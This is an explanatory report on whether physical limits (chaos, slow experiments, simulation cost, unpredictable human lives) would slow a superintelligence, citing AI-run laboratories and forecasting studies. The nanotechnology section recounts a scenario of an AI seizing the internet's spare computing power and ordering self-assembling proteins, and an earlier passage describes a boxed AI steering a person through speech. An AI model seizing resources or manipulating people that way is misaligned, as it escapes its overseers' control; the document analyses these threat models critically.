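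Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. On real data, these networks were skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states. The networks had apparently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one in which small, fast processes appear only through their average effect on large ones. This is an advantage for practical forecasts, because a learner can sometimes predict better by ignoring detail it couldn't have tracked anyway.

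### Do these limits cap the value of intelligence?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because good decisions depend on predictions and prediction has limits. In a passage Sotala quotes, Lawrence writes that beyond some point in the future "things become too misty to compute any more", and that extra computing power doesn't help. The revised version of Sotala's paper attributes the limits on long-term prediction to errors in the data, errors in the model and the time available for computing. A superintelligence could build better models and compute faster, but it would have to measure more to get better data.

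Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a mind with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It would have no advantage over people at tic-tac-toe, because people can already play it almost perfectly. It would have little advantage at a task so hard that nobody can do it well, and chaos guarantees that such tasks exist. Better instruments would help only up to a point, because quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty and chaos can quickly amplify even an atom-sized error to a visible one. Heninger and Johnson add that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

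Heninger and Johnson don't claim that intelligence becomes useless in a chaotic world. In simpler chaotic systems, the averages stay predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but climate records give a good idea of the month's total rainfall. In more complicated systems, even the averages can change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, but couldn't recover the information that chaos has destroyed.

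The argument works well against certain stories about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI system shut in a box says something to a person that slightly changes their tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could understand. To plan this, the system would have to predict every link in the chain accurately before the first one happened, with no chance to correct anything along the way.

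Critics mostly accept the physics and dispute how much it matters. For example, *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* (a forum post) points out that a simple version of the argument, in which chaos is common and plans need predictions, would also imply that people can't plan much, yet they do. To show that a superintelligence would gain little, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. Sotala likewise notes that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are close to them. This is a good reply to Lawrence's general conclusion, but a weaker one to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks have low ceilings and agree that others leave plenty of room above human ability.

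Political forecasting provides some evidence that people often fall well short of the limit. Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Robert Mugabe losing the presidency of Zimbabwe by a given date. According to Sotala, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They also did better than professional analysts who had access to classified information. Most superforecasters had no special expertise in the subjects, so the other participants were probably limited more by how they used information than by how much was available. But the questions looked only months ahead, so the results don't show that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead.

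A field's validity can also rise. Sotala notes that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until modern meteorological theory gave forecasters cues they could trust. The atmosphere hadn't changed, but forecasters had learned what to measure and how to use the measurements. A more capable learner might find reliable cues in other fields. Better theory can bring weather forecasts closer to the limit set by chaos, but not past it. Some fields lose validity as people study them. When traders discover a cue that predicts a stock's price, they trade on it until it stops working.

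Events that nobody could foresee may still have foreseeable consequences. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner admit that they have no evidence that superforecasters could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they think good forecasters could have answered the questions that followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action. A learner that keeps up with events can start each forecast from the latest facts.

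An agent that can also act on a system may not need a long forecast. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter observed that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it. One objection made in reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* was that Heninger's calculation describes a table without a player, so it can't show how good a player could become. Suppose the error in an object's position doubles every day, and an agent can measure the position and correct it to within a millimetre. If the agent does this once a day, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres, whereas without further corrections it would pass a kilometre after 20 days.

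Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push now has a large effect later. An agent can also suppress the chaos. The forum post's example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which can swing chaotically until a fast vibration holds it upright.

But control requires some way to influence the system, and a forecaster who can't push a hurricane gets no benefit from this. Commenters on LessWrong added that the control has to continue, since a chaotic system soon drifts off course once the agent loses contact with it. Other agents can also resist. If they make corrections more often, they may cancel a small push before it grows.

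Steering a process also takes as long as the process itself. If a process needs daily corrections for 30 days, an agent needs the full 30 days to steer it, however fast it thinks, because each correction depends on an observation that can't be made until that day.

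## How much do physical experiments slow a learner down?

An agent often has to wait for a slow process in order to learn how it works, just as it would to steer it. This is the central point of Kelly's 2008 essay on The Technium, which criticises "thinkism", his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. His main counterexamples are cancer and ageing. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because too much of the necessary data is missing. Getting it takes experiments, which have to wait for the cell's metabolism. Similarly, he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He still expects AI to speed up science a lot, and denies only that the discoveries would come at once.

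Kelly puts this too strongly, because old data can contain answers that nobody has looked for. Physicists have got new measurements of the strong nuclear force from the old data of JADE, a collider experiment in Hamburg that ended in 1986. That same year, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described thickened blood in people with Raynaud's disease, which makes fingers go cold and numb, while other papers reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily. Nobody seemed to have connected the two, so he proposed fish oil as a treatment, from reading alone. This was only a hypothesis until 1989, when a small clinical trial supported it. A superintelligence could probably find many more such links than people have, but it would then need to test them.

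### How long tests take

| Test | Typical duration | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a bacterial culture | Overnight to a day | Cells divide every 20 minutes at best |
| Growing a million human cells from one | About 20 days | Cells divide about once a day |
| Making a batch of advanced computer chips | 14 to 20 weeks | Over a thousand processing steps, mostly in sequence |
| Large (phase 3) clinical trial | 1 to 4 years | Recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes |
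| Fermilab's measurement of the muon's magnetism | 6 years of data collection | Number of particles needed for a precise average |

The chip figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the trial figure from the US Food and Drug Administration. In a typical example for bacteria, Smith, Wong and colleagues grew *E. coli* for 24 hours to make a reference protein (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

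A designer who needed no time to think would have saved only about two days of the more than ten months it took to develop and test Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. They could work so quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. The main trial, with 30,000 volunteers, began on 27 July and had its main result by the end of November, when 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group had fallen ill.

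A bigger trial could have been faster, up to a point. If one unvaccinated person in 1,000 falls ill each month, a trial that needs 150 cases in its placebo group could follow 50,000 people in that group for three months or 150,000 for one. But the volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only cases from two weeks after the second dose. Adding volunteers could not have shortened those six weeks, or shown within a month whether protection would last a year.

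In particle physics, building an instrument can take longer than making a discovery with it. The European laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first collided protons in it in 2009. Less than three years later, physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. A superintelligence might design a collider much faster than humans could, but it would still have to wait for the collider to be built before learning anything from it.

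### Better tests and parallel tests

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, use less material and effort for each, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It gives no evidence for that ratio, but it has some good examples of people overlooking things they could have tried. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons with the materials they had, yet the first well-documented flight with people on board was in 1783. In cases like this, people lacked the idea, and testing it would have been quick and cheap.

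How much parallel testing helps depends on the problem. Imagine a machine with a million ordered settings that works up to some threshold and fails above it. Each test takes a day and shows only whether one setting is above or below the threshold. An experimenter who does one test per round should test the middle of the remaining range each time, and needs 20 rounds. With 999 tests per round, the experimenter can divide the range into 1,000 equal parts, find the part that contains the threshold, and do the same within that part. This takes 2 rounds. In general,

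number of rounds = log(number of settings) ÷ log(tests per round + 1), rounded up

| Tests per round | Rounds (days) | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Running 999 tests per round instead of 1 makes the search ten times faster but takes about a hundred times as many tests in total. Cutting the search from two days to one multiplies the number of tests by about another 500. With one test per round and no prior knowledge of the threshold's location, a superintelligence would need the same 20 days as a competent student, because halving the remaining range with each test is already the best strategy.

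Physical tests rarely allow the shortcut from the number-guessing game, where each copy asked about a different binary digit. For example, we can't directly test whether the fifth binary digit of a machine's threshold is a one.

Parallel testing also requires the experimenter to list the tests beforehand. That is easy when the tests cover a range of values for one setting, but in research the result of one experiment often determines the next. If every experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different follow-up, a laboratory running ten rounds at once would need a billion different experiments for the tenth round alone. A better learner can rule out most of those experiments, and this is probably where intelligence saves the most time.

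Money can sometimes buy the same saving. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium, before anyone knew which would work best. *Think Twice* includes the project in a wartime burst of invention, which it attributes partly to more spending and more scientists. It exaggerates how much was new, since radar and the jet engine both existed before the war, but the war greatly sped up their development.

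Some steps need the physical product of an earlier step, so they can't be run in parallel, however much money or insight is available. A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, so breeding five generations takes about a year, however many mice the laboratory has. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) gives the familiar example that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. He argues that experiments are unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion, but concedes that some crucial ones may be impossible to replace with shorter experiments run in parallel.

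### Faster substitutes for slow tests

A learner that can't run a slow test in parallel may be able to measure something else. Loosemore's example is a researcher who waits for a silicon crystal to grow to study how chips are made. A cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a very small, quick experiment. *Think Twice* similarly proposes dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Fall time is proportional to the square root of the height, so a fall of 56 micrometres takes a thousandth as long as a fall of 56 metres. Shrinking an experiment doesn't always speed it up, though, since human cells in a smaller dish still divide about once a day.

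Medicine relies heavily on proxy measurements, which stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide and encainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. A heart monitor could show that effect within days. In a trial that measured deaths, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Better analysis of the heart recordings would probably not have revealed the danger, because the recordings showed the drugs suppressing irregular heartbeats as doctors intended.

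The amount of HIV in a patient's blood has been a much better proxy. Researchers first had to follow patients long enough to show that treatments that lowered it also prevented illness and death. After that, they could judge a new drug within months. Testing a proxy takes as long as the outcome it replaces, but many later experiments can then use it. A superintelligence could use the proxies people have already tested, but would have to wait for slow outcomes before relying on a new one.

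Loosemore thinks experiments could go much faster than they do. Companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, he says, not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if experiments had reached their maximum speed just as science ran short of scientists. With more scientists, some would find quicker methods. This is a reasonable argument that experiments could go faster, but it doesn't show how much faster. It also works better for chip manufacturing than for drug trials, where companies do complain about the wait.

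### When simulation can replace experiment

Kelly accepts that simulations can speed up research, but in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he explains why he doesn't expect them to make progress instant. A simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, so researchers have to check it against reality, which takes as long as the real process does. Kelly adds that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

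He is probably right about the body, but few questions depend on every detail. An astronomer who treats each planet as a single point can calculate a century of their movements in under a second, accurately enough to aim a spacecraft. For a simulation to replace an experiment, someone must know the rules that govern the system at the relevant scale and be able to measure its starting state. The equations must also be solvable with the available computing power, and whatever the simulation leaves out must make little difference to the answer.

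Chemistry often fails on cost. Physicists have known the basic equations that govern electrons in atoms and molecules since the 1920s, but solving them exactly for anything large is hopeless. To describe one electron, a computer could store a number for each point on a grid with ten points in each of three directions, or 1,000 numbers. But electrons influence one another, so the computer needs a number for every combination of their positions:

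numbers to store = 1,000^(number of electrons)

Describing electrons on a crude grid with ten points along each axis takes a million numbers for a helium atom, which has two electrons, and 10^30 for a water molecule, which has ten. That is far more than all the computers in the world could store. Chemists have much better methods that use approximations to avoid storing all these numbers, but common approximations are often off by more than 6 kilojoules per mole in the energy needed to start a reaction. At room temperature, an error of 6 kilojoules per mole changes the reaction's predicted speed about tenfold, so chemists still have to run many reactions to find out how fast they go.

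Simulating the movements of molecules also takes a lot of computation. The usual programs treat atoms roughly as balls on springs and advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. A computer that runs 5,000 steps a second would need more than three years, and many proteins take longer than a millisecond to fold.

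*Think Twice* predicts that a superintelligence would build far better computers, simulate visible objects for hours, and extract rules of thumb that make later simulations unnecessary. It says simulations at the time covered a few hundred atoms for a few microseconds. Simulating a gram of water for an hour in the same way would take more than 10^29 times as much computation. The rules of thumb are more promising than the large simulations, because a learner might find them from measurements or by simulating much smaller pieces of matter.

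Protein structure prediction succeeded mainly through measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind competition about as accurately as many laboratory measurements. It learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had been filling since 1971, rather than simulating the folding. By a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins from many species, because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein.

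DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Researchers can now often learn an ordinary protein's shape without an experiment that used to take months or years, so intelligence and old data can replace new experiments. But the predictions are less reliable for proteins that change shape and for the effects of a single mutation, and a structure alone doesn't show whether a drug will work. A superintelligence might have needed fewer than 170,000 structures, but how many fewer is unknown, because nobody has shown that AlphaFold learned close to as much as possible from the data.

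Robots made mostly of rigid parts are easier to simulate, because the equations take little computing power to solve. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The simulation varied details such as friction and the size of the cube, so that the real hand would resemble one more variation. The hand solved 60% of fairly easy scrambles, which take about 15 turns to undo, but only 20% of the hardest, which take 26.

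Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a desktop computer. The simulator wasn't accurate enough, so they recorded how a real drone's flight differed from the simulation and trained again with corrections. The drone won 15 of its 25 races against three champion pilots. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, which also used a network trained in simulation, beat three former world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. These systems needed very little real experience because people had already built the relevant physics into a simulator. Cloth, liquids and soft food are harder to simulate well, so a robot that learns to cook may need much more practice in a real kitchen.

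### Laboratories directed by AI

In 2025 and 2026 several teams connected language models to robotic laboratories, so that a model could propose experiments, receive the results and propose the next ones. OpenAI says that repeated cycles of testing are the bottleneck in much of life science and that such laboratories are a way to remove it.

In the project described by Smith and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply without using living cells. A laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. Each recipe combined the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and other ingredients, and the mixture then produced the protein. GPT-5 designed the first batch of recipes with no examples, then used earlier results to design new ones in each of the next five rounds. Over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, including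 29,527 in the six rounds. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

Most mixtures incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds in a row would need only 120 hours of incubation, about 3% of the six months. The rest presumably went on getting 480 plates through shared machines, preparing materials and fixing problems. More machines and better organisation could have made the project much faster, and the last three rounds took only two months.

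It's hard to say how GPT-5 compares with human scientists as a learner, because no human team had the same robots for the same six months. GPT-5 also had a great deal of help from people, who wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new ones GPT-5 suggested, and changed several solutions when repeated tests gave inconsistent results. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the best published recipe. At about the same time, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against giving the model all the credit.

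The project also used a quick test as a proxy, and the system's lessons from it carried over only partly. The robots tested recipes on plates with tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, while the cost comparison used larger tubes. Two of the best recipes cost almost the same per gram in the tubes, $422 and $430, but in the wells the second produced about two and a half times as much protein as the first. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts large enough to see with a standard method.

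Chemists have run similar projects with Maria, a system from the company Molecule.one that combines AI with an automated laboratory. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that is useful for making drugs but often works badly, and suggested adding a mild oxidant. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield, the share of the possible product that the reaction makes, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. People wrote the prompts and corrected and approved the experiments. They later repeated some of the reactions by hand, and the improvement held for 11 of the 14 pairs of ingredients they tried.

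In a later project with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini and Maria spent three days in October 2026 developing an idea for a new reaction and a plan to test it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, Maria then planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists adjusted the plan, the robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready about six days after that. Planning the experiments a thousand times faster would have shortened the round by less than half an hour.

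The first round mostly failed because nearly all of the 384 experiments combined two incompatible ingredients, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. Neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen the problem. Chemists found the cause by examining the products. One experiment without that combination had worked, and the next round, which used a replacement ingredient, succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. A learner that had foreseen the problem would have saved more than a week, so better judgement would have helped far more here than faster thinking. The 384 tests also provided much less information than that many tests could have, because almost all of them shared the same mistake.

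A laboratory with fast enough tests doesn't need to run many at once. A project called PoLARIS made nanomaterials in small moving droplets, measured how brightly they glowed, and used each result to choose the next recipe. People chose the starting materials and the property to improve. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. At that pace, the search for a threshold among a million settings would take two hours, running one test at a time.

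In other projects, ordinary laboratory work limited the pace. A Swedish system produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids, but the researchers chose to test ones that involved only five of the amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. People still did some of the physical tasks. At an American national laboratory, robots let researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, but preparing an experiment for the robot could take a scientist and an engineer weeks, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. The laboratory built an AI system to do this preparation. In a test reported in R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the physical robot could fully carry out two of five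 planned experiments.

These reports cast doubt on Loosemore's claim that laboratories are held back by a shortage of scientists rather than by their experiments. That may have been true in 2011, but ideas are now so easy to generate that the bottleneck has moved. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that algorithms now suggest materials faster than laboratories can test them. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), a Google scientist said the difficulty was shifting towards choosing which experiments to run. A superintelligence should be very good at choosing experiments and at designing better laboratories. But most of these projects adjusted recipes that someone could test within about a day, so they are poor evidence about research that depends on animals or patients.

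### Could a superintelligence build nanotechnology with few experiments?

Kelly wrote his essay in response to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In the passage he quotes, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out how to design artificial proteins within hours. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device controlled by sound. The device then builds more advanced nanotechnology. The plan takes a few days because none of its experiments fail.

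Molecular nanotechnology means using machines to build things by guiding individual molecules into place. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that a manipulator made of atoms would be too bulky to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that atoms would stick to it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up atoms with tiny fingers, and he pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells that build proteins by bringing the right parts together. Smalley answered that biological machines work in water, which limits what they can make. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments.

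Drexler also gave a reason to expect that few experiments would be needed. In a 1981 paper, he pointed out that designing a protein may be easier than predicting the shape of a natural one, because a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably. This approach has since worked very well, though for years many protein designers had to test hundreds or thousands of candidates to find a few that would stick to a chosen target. With BindCraft, a method published in 2025, an average of 46% of designs worked, with rates ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target.

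A device with many new parts needs all of them to work. If it has ten parts and each design has an independent 46% chance of working, the whole device works the first time with probability

0.46^10 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,400. A superintelligence could order ten versions of each part and test them all in one round. The chance of having at least one working version of every part would then be about 98%. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that each failed design must cost another round, but it depends on the failures being independent. In the Gemini project, one unforeseen incompatibility spoiled nearly all of the 384 experiments. A wrong assumption about how the parts behave together could likewise spoil every version of a device.

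Yudkowsky's side can answer that a superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes. The laws of physics are known at the scales that matter here, living cells show that molecular machines are possible, and laboratories have published a great deal of data. Loosemore and *Think Twice* also predict that very small machines would make experiments much faster. If the first crude devices worked, they could speed up the development of the next ones.

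The critics' best point is that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. titotal, the physicist who criticised the claim about the falling apple, argued in 2023 that even a superintelligence would have to approximate the quantum equations and check the results by experiment. Protein design works so well partly because scientists spent decades measuring proteins and collecting the results in the Protein Data Bank. There is no similar database for machines that build hard materials one molecule at a time. Researchers have used microscope tips to move individual atoms on a few kinds of surface, but those experiments provide very little data. A design could also depend on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as how a particular surface behaves in salty water. The speedup people hope to get from tiny machines also can't help with the experiments needed to build the first ones.

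The two sides disagree mainly about the number of rounds of experiments. If each round of ordering, making and testing molecules takes two weeks, ten rounds take 20 weeks and a hundred take almost four years. The Singularity Institute's version requires the first order to work. Today's protein designers can sometimes get a single part with a simple job right on the first order, but nobody has come close to that with a self-assembling machine that builds other machines. Ten rounds is easier to believe, especially for a device made from proteins. For hard materials, where so little data exists, it might take many rounds just to develop the first useful proxy or simulation.

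## How quickly could a machine learn to predict and influence people?

A machine would also need tests to learn about people, but a test can be as short as a conversation. A reply to a message can arrive within seconds, and a machine can hold thousands of conversations at once. Other facts about people take decades to observe. The speed of learning also depends on whether the machine has to predict how people behave on average, what one person will choose next, how someone's life will turn out, or how political and economic events will unfold. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another.

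### Crowds and single choices

Averages are the easiest to predict, as insurance analysts' forecasts of deaths and accidents show. Suppose a charity writes to 100,000 people, each with an independent 2% chance of donating. Nobody can say who will donate, but the number of donors will very probably be between 1,900 and 2,100. The forecast can still fail if something changes everyone's chances at once, such as a scandal at the charity.

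*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict the choices of individuals. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote them as text. In some of the experiments, a person repeatedly picks one of two options and learns from the results which one pays better. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, which took five days on a single chip.

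The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from its training. For each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything that person had done so far, and gave each option a probability. The reported scores imply that it typically gave about 64% to the option the person actually chose, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from its training data, though its lead was sometimes small. On a set of logic questions, it gave people's actual answers a probability of about 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

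Critics of Centaur have mostly objected to calling it a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that two systems can produce the same choices by entirely different processes. These objections may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions, at least while conditions resemble those in the training data.

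*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) raises an objection that matters more here. The paper grants that Centaur predicts the next choice well, but reports that the model's behaviour systematically differs from people's when it acts out a whole experiment alone. Binz and colleagues had found a closer match in their own simulations. In one, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 and people earned 52.8. The two results come from different experiments, so both may be right.

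Acting alone is harder because the model has to build on its own guesses. When it predicts one choice at a time, it sees what the person really did before it makes the next prediction. At 64% per choice, the probability of getting a sequence of 20 choices exactly right is

0.64^20 ≈ 0.00013

or about one in 7,500. That is far better than the one in a million that blind guessing between two options would achieve, but it's hopeless as a basis for a plan that depends on every step. A system that is talking to someone rarely needs such a plan, because it can read each reply before it writes the next message.

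### The course of a life

A forecast of someone's life made years ahead can't be corrected step by step in this way. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the best-known test of such forecasts, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from an American study that has followed thousands of children born in large cities around 2000. 160 teams used information collected by age nine to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

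The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, such as income, the parents' relationship and teachers' reports. They could train their models on 2,121 families, and the organisers scored the final predictions on 1,591 others. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best R² for school grades was 0.19, which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables chosen by an expert. For some outcomes, the teams also had few examples to learn from. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the share of families with an eviction as 6%, so the training data contained at most about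 130 such families.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked into why the predictions were so poor. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for people with those records. A better learner can reduce only the learning error. Lowering the irreducible error requires more or better information about each person, or a shorter forecast period.

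They then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, deliberately including many for whom the best model had been badly wrong. Four of the children illustrate what the model had missed (grades run from 1 to 4, and the names are pseudonyms):

- Bella's father died unexpectedly after the last survey the model could use, her mother became depressed, and Bella started to struggle at school.
- Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he was doing his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother made him work upstairs again and his grades recovered.
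- Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and the survey hadn't asked about that kind of help.
- Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 and reported 1.25. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it couldn't convey that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

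These stories make it plausible that much of the error was unavoidable with the available data. They can't show how much, because a reason for bad grades is easy to find after the fact. Many children lose a parent or play video games and still do well.

More data would not necessarily fix the problem. In an earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg and colleagues explain that adding families reduces only the learning error. Adding information about each family can reduce the irreducible error, but also gives the model more to learn. Even a simple model that used 1,000 pieces of information and every pair of them would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from about 2,000 families. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts know in advance which pieces or pairs are likely to matter, but a superintelligence might,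 and so need far fewer families.

The pattern extends beyond the six original outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A model that used a single piece of information typically had an R² only 0.01 lower.

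Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But predicting height didn't take a sophisticated model, since one that used only the child's sex and relative height at age nine did just as well. Many of the most predictable outcomes change slowly, and an earlier survey had already measured them.

Newer methods and different data might improve on these numbers. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and they say newer models trained on many kinds of data might do better. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models that read essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* had an R² of only 0.013 for how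 long people lived, but it relied on basic social and demographic facts, and a medical history might have helped a good deal.

Cantrell and colleagues also mention a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children. People know much of what determines their behaviour but never write it down. A machine could often learn more by asking one good question than by analysing old records more cleverly, if people were willing to answer honestly.

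### Political and economic events

Events depend on many people at once, along with accidents that no survey covers. Forecasting tournaments measure how well anyone can predict them. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the superforecasters, used the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is

score = 2 × (1 − probability given to what actually happened)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, about what someone would get by putting 65% on the correct answer every time. The other participants scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%. In the second year, the superforecasters improved to 0.07, equivalent to about 81%, although different questions may account for some of the change.

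Much of the superforecasters' skill was in breaking questions down. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether tests could detect polonium after so many years. Then he listed the ways it might have got there: Israel could have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies could have done it, or someone could have contaminated the remains later to make Israel look guilty. Each possibility raised the chance of a positive test.

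Sotala suggests that an AI could investigate all such branches at the same time while keeping track of the overall question. People seem to benefit from something similar, since forecasters who shared information in teams beat comparable individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year. Working in parallel would make each of the AI's forecasts quicker and probably better, but the AI would have to wait just as long to find out whether they were right.

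AI forecasters have improved quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its forecasting test for language models. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026. That would not show how much more accurate anyone could become on questions of this kind.

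A model can also practise predicting past events, as AI weather models do, but if it was trained on recent text, that text usually includes the outcome. To make the model predict the outcome rather than recall it, a developer has to train it only on text from before the event, or find events too obscure for it to have memorised.

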